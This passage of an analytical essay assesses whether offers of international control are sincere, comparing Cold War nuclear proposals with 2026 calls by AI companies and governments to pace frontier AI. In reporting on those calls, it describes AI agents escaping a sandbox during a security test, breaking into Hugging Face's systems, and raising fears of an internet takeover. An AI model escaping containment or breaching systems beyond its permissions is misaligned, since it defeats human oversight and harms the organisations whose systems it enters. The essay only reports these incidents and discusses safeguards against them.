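Many people took the offer for a sham. An American diplomat interviewed in ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), an oral history, remembered that people thought it "impossible and ridiculous" and an attempt to sabotage the talks. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence whom Time called the administration's most tenacious hard-liner, championed the offer. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, one official later claimed that the aim was to make the talks fail so that the deployment could go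 ahead, but others denied it. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, said that the best way to justify the missiles to protesters was to show a willingness to eliminate them (History News Network).

The Soviet Union refused, the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation left the talks. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000. His drafters were in much the same position as Perle. According to the National Security Archive, they thought the chance of American acceptance was close to zero and valued the proposal as propaganda. Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons. So even planners who expected a refusal had considered the consequences of acceptance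 and found them tolerable.

Reagan's government had already proposed eliminating the intermediate-range missiles, so when Moscow then suggested the same, the Americans were "more inclined to consider the suggestion", according to *Milestones*, the State Department's history. They had several chances to back out. For a time the Soviets insisted that Reagan first give up his planned missile defence, which he refused to do, and NATO's military commander opposed removing all the missiles from Europe. But after Moscow dropped its condition and NATO's foreign ministers approved the plan in the summer of 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December.

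According to Brookings (2016), the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet. That ratio made the exchange easier for the United States to honour than an equal one, but the American missiles had already been deployed, and many officials had worked hard to get them there.

Soviet acceptance also tested the American demand for inspections anywhere and at any time. Washington meant to give up the missiles but had not thought through this demand, and had to narrow it to protect its own secrets. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) finds that by 1987 most proposals for still more intrusive inspection came from the Soviet side.

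The treaty does not prove that the offer was sincere from the start, because agreement came about six years after the speech. In 1981 the American missiles had not yet been deployed, and some of the officials behind the offer wanted them to be. Reagan might have overruled those officials if Moscow had accepted at once, and the treaty makes that seem more likely than it did to sceptics in 1981.

### Reading the answer

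If an offerer carries out its terms after its rival accepts, that is the best available evidence that it was sincere, even if its own publicity bound it to follow through. Backing out is strong evidence that it was not. Bargaining is harder to interpret because sincere and insincere offerers both do it, but the points they dispute can help distinguish them. A sincere offerer will mostly argue about the points that are still open. An offerer that wanted a refusal has to reopen points its rival has just accepted, as the United States did in September 1955.

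An offerer can have honest reasons to back away from its offer. If it says that the facts have changed, an observer can check whether it knew those facts when it made the offer, and whether it proposes a replacement of similar scope. In 1955 the Americans had long known about the problem of hidden stockpiles, and they replaced their earlier terms with inspection without any agreed disarmament. The same retreat might deserve no blame if, for example, the offerer had discovered that a safeguard did not work.

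Opposition at home is a weaker excuse than it seems. If the senate blocks a treaty that the president wanted, the rival should trust the country's next offer less unless the senate has changed.

The rival's acceptance may itself be insincere. The Soviet Union accepted the British and French plan as a basis for talks in September 1954, went back to demanding the immediate destruction of all nuclear stocks in February, and changed back in March. An offerer that has seen such reversals may hesitate because it doubts the rival, and in that case its hesitation is little evidence of whether its own offer was sincere.

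### What a rival can do cheaply

A rival can test an offer without risking its security on full acceptance. It can accept part of the offer on condition that the offerer reaffirm the rest. The condition matters because an offerer can take a concession and then make new demands. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted three Western points without discharging any soldiers, and within four months it had learned that the United States would not stand by them.

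A second possibility is a pilot inspection. At the 1955 summit, Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, suggested an experimental zone of inspection and arms limits in central Europe. In August, Stassen and the Soviet diplomats discussed a plan for mixed panels of experts to try out methods at a few sites in each country. The Soviet side asked about it two or three times.

The value of a trial depends on whether an insincere offerer would go through with it. Suppose Sudmark thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Norland means its offer, and would gain 10 from a genuine agreement and lose 10 from a betrayal. Accepting outright would cost it 4 on average, so it refuses. Now suppose that Sudmark first asks for a trial inspection of one Norland laboratory, and that 90 percent of sincere offerers would agree but only 20 percent of insincere ones. If Sudmark accepts the whole offer only after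 a successful trial, it gains on average

0.3 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.3.

Sudmark should therefore ask for the trial as long as holding it lowers Sudmark's payoff by less than 1.3. If 60 percent of insincere offerers would also agree to the trial, the result is 2.7 − 4.2 = −1.5, and Sudmark should still refuse the full offer after a successful trial. A visit to a laboratory that Norland was happy to show anyway would be worthless.

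The rival can also offer to accept the terms if the two sides swap roles and the offerer takes the harder part. In 1946, Gromyko could have agreed to uranium surveys and plant inspections provided that both began in the United States a year before they began in the Soviet Union. If the order was only for technical convenience, the Americans could have agreed. A refusal would have been less conclusive, because they had a real reason to fear the larger Soviet army, but they would have had to give that reason and say what would satisfy them.

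These probes are low-risk only for a rival that could tolerate having them accepted. If Gromyko was right that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, Stalin could not risk a counteroffer that Washington might accept, because his government would then have been the one that had to carry out the terms, bargain further or back out.

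## AI companies' calls for an international agency

In 1946 Gromyko could have tested the American offer by accepting part of it, because the United States owned the bombs and could have handed them over. A company that calls for an international agency cannot be tested this way, because only governments can create one. The company can repeat its call every year without giving anything up.

On its own, a company can bind itself by contract, give outsiders access to its laboratories, publish measurements that its rivals would like to have, and lobby for a particular law in a country where legislators listen to it. A company that would really obey a world agency should be willing to obey a national one first. Observers can therefore compare the powers a company recommends for an international agency with those it recommends for its national regulator.

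### What OpenAI has proposed

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency they proposed would have authority over every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deployed them. They wanted it to leave weaker systems alone, and warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", in a passage that The Decoder reprints.

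Altman then shifted his emphasis to competition between states. In July 2024 he set out steps to ensure that "democratic AI" would prevail over "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*). The idea of an international body returned in several versions in 2026.

| Date | Who would take part | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Every project above a threshold | Inspect systems, require audits, restrict deployment |
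| May 2026 | Governments, led by the United States and including China | Set safety standards, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy |
| 8 June 2026 | The leading AI projects | Coordinate, and slow development when needed |
| 1 July 2026 | Governments and independent experts, led by the United States | Set standards, assess risks, give the technology to members that follow the rules |
| 21 September 2026 | Countries, led by the United States | Agree on technical standards, measurements and incident reports |
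| 30 November 2026 | AI companies | Limit capability, with limits that loosen as safety improves |

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed the May version on the eve of President Trump's visit to Beijing (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026)). It would have linked the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with other countries' safety institutes, according to Digital Today. Altman made the July proposal in the Financial Times. Its central promise was to share the technology with countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). Eisenhower's 1953 offer included a similar inducement. In September, just before the UN General Assembly, OpenAI asked the US government to lead work on standards that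 would also cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026)).

The international authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 could have inspected OpenAI's own facilities. Its later proposals largely replace inspection with standards and measurement, and give the United States the leading role. There may be good reasons for these changes, since a standards body is easier to found than an inspectorate, and Washington is more likely to support a plan that the American government might lead. But the later proposals would also burden OpenAI less if governments adopted them.

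In June 2026, OpenAI called for a future international organization that could help slow AI development, but it did not want an existing American office to be able to block releases. On 3 June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, but its role was "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. Five days later, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that there should ultimately be an international organization, and that it should make it possible for the world to slow frontier development when needed.

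OpenAI's position changed after a summer of accidents. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. This endorsement is better evidence of sincerity than the international proposals, because all four bills had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor, so it could help turn them into binding law within weeks. The bills cover designating independent risk assessors, registering auditors, protecting children who use chatbots, and screening orders for synthetic genes, but none would let a regulator stop a model.

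*Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, in The Information, reports that Altman told employees in October about three routes the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Remarks to staff are probably the closest thing to a government's cabinet papers that outsiders will see from an AI company, and they need the same caution. Altman was describing options, and the prospect of one company disabling the rest gives a firm a reason to want an international agency as well as a temptation to be that company.

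That autumn OpenAI also promised "concrete policy proposals for pacing the frontier soon", in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, was less concrete. It proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people and requiring proof of safeguards before companies pass each threshold. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. As Constantin pointed out the same day, they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

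Downes's verdict is too harsh, since a company can be serious about a limit before it knows the right number. But the omissions matter, because a sincere offerer would carry out its stated terms and the essay states none. If Google had accepted on 1 December, neither company would have had to do anything differently on 2 December. The essay is an invitation to negotiate, and observers will learn more from what OpenAI later agrees to in writing.

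### Before the Security Council

France convened the Security Council on 23 September for its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman rejected any level of catastrophic risk, whether 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. He asked for common ways to test models and assess risks, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted accidents reported quickly and said the standards should not lock in the lead of companies already ahead.

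Amodei, who joined by video, said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity and that the problem was bigger than any one company. He promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary", according to ABC News, and claimed that it had the best safety record in the industry. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally in the past and would do so again.

Most of this talk carried little risk for the speakers. Trump had rejected global regulation the day before, so there was almost no chance that governments would accept the two men's proposals, and an insincere offer is least risky when the audience cannot accept it.

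But the same fact also made the speeches somewhat risky. Both companies are American and depend on the goodwill of an administration that had just dismissed the idea they were advocating. Bowen found that rival governments look for leaders who act against people they depend on, and by that standard a chief executive who contradicts the president at the UN has taken a risk. OpenAI reduced the risk by insisting that the United States should lead, which a White House worried about China could accept.

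### Amodei's three steps and Hassabis's three bodies

Amodei (2026), who has not called for an agency like the IAEA, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same continuing access as employees. They could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report accidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff in this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help to do so because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

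Amodei gave two reasons for writing when he did. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July, during an internal security test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped confinement and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

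The order of steps helps an observer because the first step is within Anthropic's own power, whatever the company thinks of a treaty, and it said it would take that step at once, without waiting for anyone. The last step is much vaguer, and its terms would look one-sided to Beijing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wants Washington to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", the rules that deny China the best chips. China would open its laboratories to some form of checking while remaining short of chips. Amodei may have sound reasons for this, as Vannevar Bush had for giving up the bomb in stages. But he also writes that pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, and a rival who reads that has little reason to think the last step is near.

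Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, described a fuller set of institutions than either of them. In a Guardian interview in October 2023, he suggested starting with a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. He hoped to see this followed by an international research centre for AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and perhaps one day by a body like the IAEA that would audit AI systems.

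Hassabis's list usefully separates jobs that other proposals combine, since assessing how dangerous a system is takes different people from those who can order a company to admit inspectors. But the only body that would impose anything on Google comes last and has no date. The panel of scientists and the shared laboratory would be useful to Google DeepMind and would take nothing from it. The Baruch Plan similarly put American disarmament in an undated last stage, and the same two explanations are possible here. Hassabis may think auditors need a science of AI safety before they can audit, or he may find the early stages more comfortable. Google could settle this by admitting auditors now.

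### Pauses and published scores

OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken action as well as making speeches. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which a company tests software (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after another escape. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) gives the start date as 20 September, three days before Altman addressed the Security Council, though the article is a machine-written summary of a report by The Verge. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

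A pause of this kind is a sunk cost, and a large one when competing companies are only months apart. Its value as a signal is lower here for two reasons. First, both pauses followed accidents, and any prudent company would stop a system that had just escaped containment, whatever its view of treaties. Second, OpenAI was short of computing power. On 11 September, after Altman had discussed a joint pause with staff, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 monthly plan because it could not serve them all. Chips that are not training a new model can serve paying customers, so the pause may have cost less than it would have in a normal month. Outsiders cannot tell how much less, because OpenAI has not said which work stopped or how it used the chips instead.

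On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that no accident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. He also notes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Because nothing forced Anthropic to delay, the decision is a better sign of its preferences than a pause after an escape, provided that the company would otherwise have been ready to begin in November. Only its staff, and perhaps its evaluators, know whether it would have been.

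Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026)). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation of this difference. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for less than two weeks, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

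The gap is easy to defend. A company that waits alone for 90 days gives its rivals a three-month advantage, while a law makes all of them wait. The share price matters more for interpreting the signal. A costly signal has to cost more than the publicity is worth, and investors that morning seem to have thought the whole package made the company more valuable. One day's trading has many causes, and executives may care about losing the race as well as the share price. But Amodei describes a gain from good behaviour. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and relies on this pressure to spread the practice. An observer should therefore assume that Anthropic's visible acts of restraint earn it something and ask whether they cost more than that.

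The embedded evaluators are the strongest item on either company's list. They began work in the autumn, they reduce the company's secrecy for as long as they stay, and they can notice if other promises lapse.

OpenAI's published test scores are harder to judge. On 22 November Pachocki released the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Suppose a model reads *n* fragments and had given each one a probability *p* just before it appeared. Its loss is the average surprise,

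loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the main figures. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of roughly 2.7 if the company uses natural logarithms. Its models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, or 2.1. Pachocki suggests that companies agree not to pass a first limit on this scale until they can monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

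OpenAI had kept the score private since at least 2019, so publishing it gave competitors information. The score has two faults as the basis for an agreement, which Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan described on 4 December. First, each company measures its models on its own unpublished code, and a loss of 0.8 on one collection of code might be 0.9 on another, so the companies' scores cannot be compared. Second, the score covers only pretraining. Kaplan gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of capability. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. A cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

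Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve with these objections and called for outside evaluators inside the companies. This specific counteroffer from a rival repairs the weakest point of OpenAI's proposal, its lack of verification. OpenAI's reply will be better evidence of its sincerity than the proposal was, because a company that wants a limit has little reason to refuse a common test held by a third party, while one that wanted only the announcement will object to the details.

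### Releases, retreats and lobbying

Both companies released new models in the week between their calls to slow down and Altman and Amodei's addresses to the Security Council. Like American bomb production in 1946, the releases are weak evidence that the offers were insincere. The models had already been trained, and Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. Another month of testing before release would have been a visible gesture, but rivals would have released their models anyway, so a sincere company might well have skipped it.

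OpenAI's research goals are stronger evidence of whether its proposal is sincere. In June it said its first goal was an automated AI researcher, and on 8 September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had reached an earlier target of a "research intern" and expected the full version by March 2028. The proposed organization would control how fast this technology develops. Altman and Pachocki argue that people will need such systems to make AI safe. That may be true, but a company that only wanted to build them first could make the same argument. OpenAI also says in its principles that it expects periods of working with governments and international agencies to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". In the same document, it reserves the right to revise the principles and promises to be open about any changes.

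Anthropic used that kind of freedom in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited this in a statement of 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and gathered more than a thousand signatures. The voluntary delay nine months later counts in Anthropic's favour, since it paused when it no longer had to, but it does not restore the value of its promises. Rival companies and foreign governments now know that Anthropic can withdraw a pledge under competitive pressure, which is when the pledge would matter.

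On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, would not require evaluators to be licensed, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The leak is useful because the company did not write the draft for the public. Like OpenAI's June blueprint, the draft would let the government examine models but seldom block them. Requiring court approval does protect companies from a president who wants to punish one of them, and lobbyists often draft what they think can pass. But both documents propose less than Altman did in May 2023, when he told a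 Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence.

AI companies and their leaders have funded different sides of the debate over regulation. Brockman was a founding donor of Leading the Future. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the committee would spend more than $100 million on American elections and oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. Brockman gave as an individual, but he signed the essay of 30 November as OpenAI's president. In February 2026, the month it dropped its pause commitments, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Donations this large show what people want from legislators more clearly than essays do, because spending to elect opponents of regulation makes the donor's own proposal harder to enact.

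### The capture argument

Many critics think that large AI companies ask for regulation because it would hurt smaller ones. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs, and it is one route to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Suppose that a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion spends a quarter of one percent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $100 million spends half and closes. If the closures bring the large company another $200 million in yearly profit, it gains $150 million a year from the law, and would lobby for it even if the law made nobody safer.

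The size of this effect depends on whom the law covers. Lehane wants the rules to apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and to exempt start-ups and small developers. The small firm in the example would then pay nothing and survive. A start-up that grew to the threshold would have to pay the $50 million, but training a frontier model already costs far more. Capture by compliance cost is therefore a good explanation for a law that licenses every developer, but not for the laws that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly proposed. Observers should check whether the exemption survives in the final text, since it would be easy to trade away.

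A more serious version of the argument concerns speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when it asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown can protect a leader in ways that depend on the kind of limit.

If company A's models score 100 on some scale, company B's score 90, and each company gains 2.5 points a month, B is four months behind. Under a ceiling of 110 points, A reaches the limit after four months and B catches up four months later. Under a speed limit that halves both companies' progress, the gap stays at 10 points, but A's lead doubles from four months to eight.

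OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, has proposed ceilings. Anthropic has proposed speed limits and objected to OpenAI's ceiling. Each company's scheme suits its place in the race, which should make legislators wary of adopting either as written. This does not prove that either company chose its scheme for that reason. Both have technical arguments, and Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning would hold whoever made it. If Anthropic fell behind and still wanted speed limits, there would be much less reason for suspicion.

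On 18 September subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The request is some evidence of sincerity, because a company that intended no joint slowdown would have less use for a waiver. But a waiver is easy to request, and a firm can cite the lack of one for years as its reason for not acting. The lawsuit has also made it riskier for companies to talk about slowing down, whether or not they are sincere.

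Sympathetic readers reject the charge of self-interest. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a response to Amodei's January essay, credits him with a genuine sense of obligation to describe what is coming, while Quartz read the same essay partly as a "positioning statement". Both readings can be right, since a company can profit from an agreement it would faithfully keep.

The capture argument also does not explain the steps companies have taken alone. Rules raise a rival's costs only if they bind the rival, and Anthropic's delay and embedded evaluators, like OpenAI's pauses, left every competitor free to go ahead. A company that wanted regulation purely to hurt its rivals would lobby for it while continuing to train at full speed. Vanity, fear of lawsuits, a wish to please investors or sincere worry could explain the unilateral steps.

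### Costly steps that outsiders could check

The most useful steps are those that a company could take soon, that an insincere company would dislike, and that somebody outside could confirm.

OpenAI could state a provisional figure for the loss that marks its first limit, because it has published its curve and knows at what point its models became able to do original mathematics. It could give an independent laboratory unpublished code on which to test every company's models, which would answer Kaplan's first objection. For the September pause, it could publish a dated record, signed by an auditor, of which training runs stopped, how many chips went to other uses and what it required before restarting. It would give up the most by supporting a law that lets CAISI block a release, because it could not later withdraw the law as it can withdraw a principle.

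Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company. It could let them publish their findings without its permission, so that the public would learn if it broke a promise. It could restore its pause commitment in a form it cannot revoke alone, such as a contract with a trustee. It could also publish the bills it gives to legislators, which would do it no harm if its private requests match its essays.

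Google DeepMind has the simplest option, which is to admit the same evaluators on the same terms.

All three companies could also make conditional pledges. Anthropic, for example, could sign a contract to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next, which would take effect when OpenAI and Google sign the same contract and accept the same inspectors. Suppose a company that does not want to slow down would gain 2 from the publicity and lose 8 from actually waiting 60 days. If there is a 30 percent chance that the others will sign, it can expect 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −0.4 from the pledge and will not make it. A company that would gain 10 from a matched slowdown can expect 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. But if the others have only a 10 percent chance of signing, the company that does not want to slow down can expect a gain of 1.2 and will sign too. A pledge therefore works as a signal when it is easy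 to accept, with few partners and terms that are already drafted. In September, Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's essay within days, but eleven weeks later each company had its own scheme. If Anthropic had offered such a contract in September, the public would have learned more from whether they signed than from their welcome.

The companies say they want an international body, but none of the steps taken so far is international. A company could invite evaluators from another country's safety institute to work in its laboratory for three months under the rules it would accept from a world agency. The visit would show what such inspection disrupts and what secrets it exposes, as Stassen's mixed panels might have in 1955. If the American government forbade the visit, the company could publish the refusal.

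## American and British positions on international control of AI

In 1946 the United States, then the leader in nuclear technology, offered to put atomic energy under international control. In 2026 the heads of leading American AI companies are asking for international rules on AI, and the US government is refusing. President Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the UN on 22 September 2026. Three days later he and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI accidents. Both the refusal and the agreement help in judging what the US government would accept.

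### Reasons for the refusal

The American position was settled a year earlier. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that good outcomes depend more on sovereign nations and free citizens than on bureaucracies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had complained that many international efforts promoted burdensome rules or had come under Chinese influence.

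Officials also say openly that they want to stay ahead. In May 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that keeping the American lead over China was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Trump gave a similar reason in September for his reluctance to add guardrails. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that he wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is" and regarded the Justice Department as the main safeguard.

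Trump gave up praise abroad by refusing international control of AI. A government that meant to keep its lead could have won that praise with a generous speech. His refusal is therefore a reason to believe him, though not a very strong one, because many of his supporters distrust the UN and a refusal pleases them.

The refusal made the government's motives easier to see. Historians waited decades to read Truman's and Strauss's private remarks about protecting the American advantage, but Bessent spoke about the American lead on television. A rival that hears him knows it would have to offer Washington something worth more than that lead, or wait until the lead shrinks.

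The most direct way to test whether an offer is sincere is to accept it and see whether the offerer follows through. Other governments could do this with Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, which led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They cannot do it with Trump, who has refused international control of AI and so has offered no terms to accept.

### The biological weapons proposal

Trump has made one offer of international control at the UN, though it concerned biological weapons. On 23 September 2025 he told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has banned these weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors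 might learn the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories.

The speech did not explain who would run the system, what data it would use or whether American laboratories would have to supply any, so any government could praise the idea without committing itself. The convention still has no inspectors. Its members set up a working group on compliance and verification in 2022, which gave Washington an obvious place to submit a design. A draft that opened American laboratories on the same terms as foreign ones would be good evidence that the offer was serious, because it would reverse the 2001 decision.

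### The agreement with China

The AI talks with China began at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Bessent said then that the two governments would set up a best-practices protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade talks in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

The White House fact sheet on that visit announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" (Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese state news agency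 wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout its account, which otherwise matched the American one (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for or what each side would tell the other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The summit brought no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts was an attempt to make the relationship more durable.

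The most detailed agenda came from the Chinese side. On 2 October 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out three subjects for the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss"). The two countries would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it does not. The third subject was bringing more countries into the discussion. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that both governments planned to work on specific problems because time was short.

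The Chinese foreign ministry said less. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

Bessent raised expectations again on 10 November, saying that the Shenzhen summit the following week would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also warned that nobody should have illusions about the two countries' differences. A week later there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds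 Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The account does not mention a session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The claim of an agreement needs better support, because BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and the Chinese account does not mention such an agreement. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting or a result by the start of December.

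The trade talks between the same two governments moved faster than their AI dialogue. Trump and Xi chartered a Board of Trade in May to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and officials held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two governments can evidently set up a working body within six months when they want one. The comparison is a little unfair, since officials have negotiated tariffs for generations and have no agreed definition of a runaway model, but it still suggests that the AI dialogue had a lower priority.

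The United States also kept competing with China during the talks. A rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Like bomb production in 1946, this is weak evidence of bad faith, and the United States had never promised to relax its chip controls.

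### What an incident notice would show

An incident channel leaves each government in control of its own models, chips and laws, with no inspections. It could still provide better evidence of intentions than a plan for a world agency, because a government has to act each time something goes wrong.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The agreement described which events required notification. Neither the American nor the British government has yet publicly described such events for AI.

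Suppose a country has a 50 percent chance of a serious AI incident in any three months, and never has more than one. A government that sincerely intends to use the incident-reporting channel reports 80 percent of its incidents, while one that joined for show reports 10 percent. If the other side initially puts the chance that its partner is sincere at 30 percent, a single notice raises that estimate to 77 percent, because a sincere partner is eight times as likely to send one.

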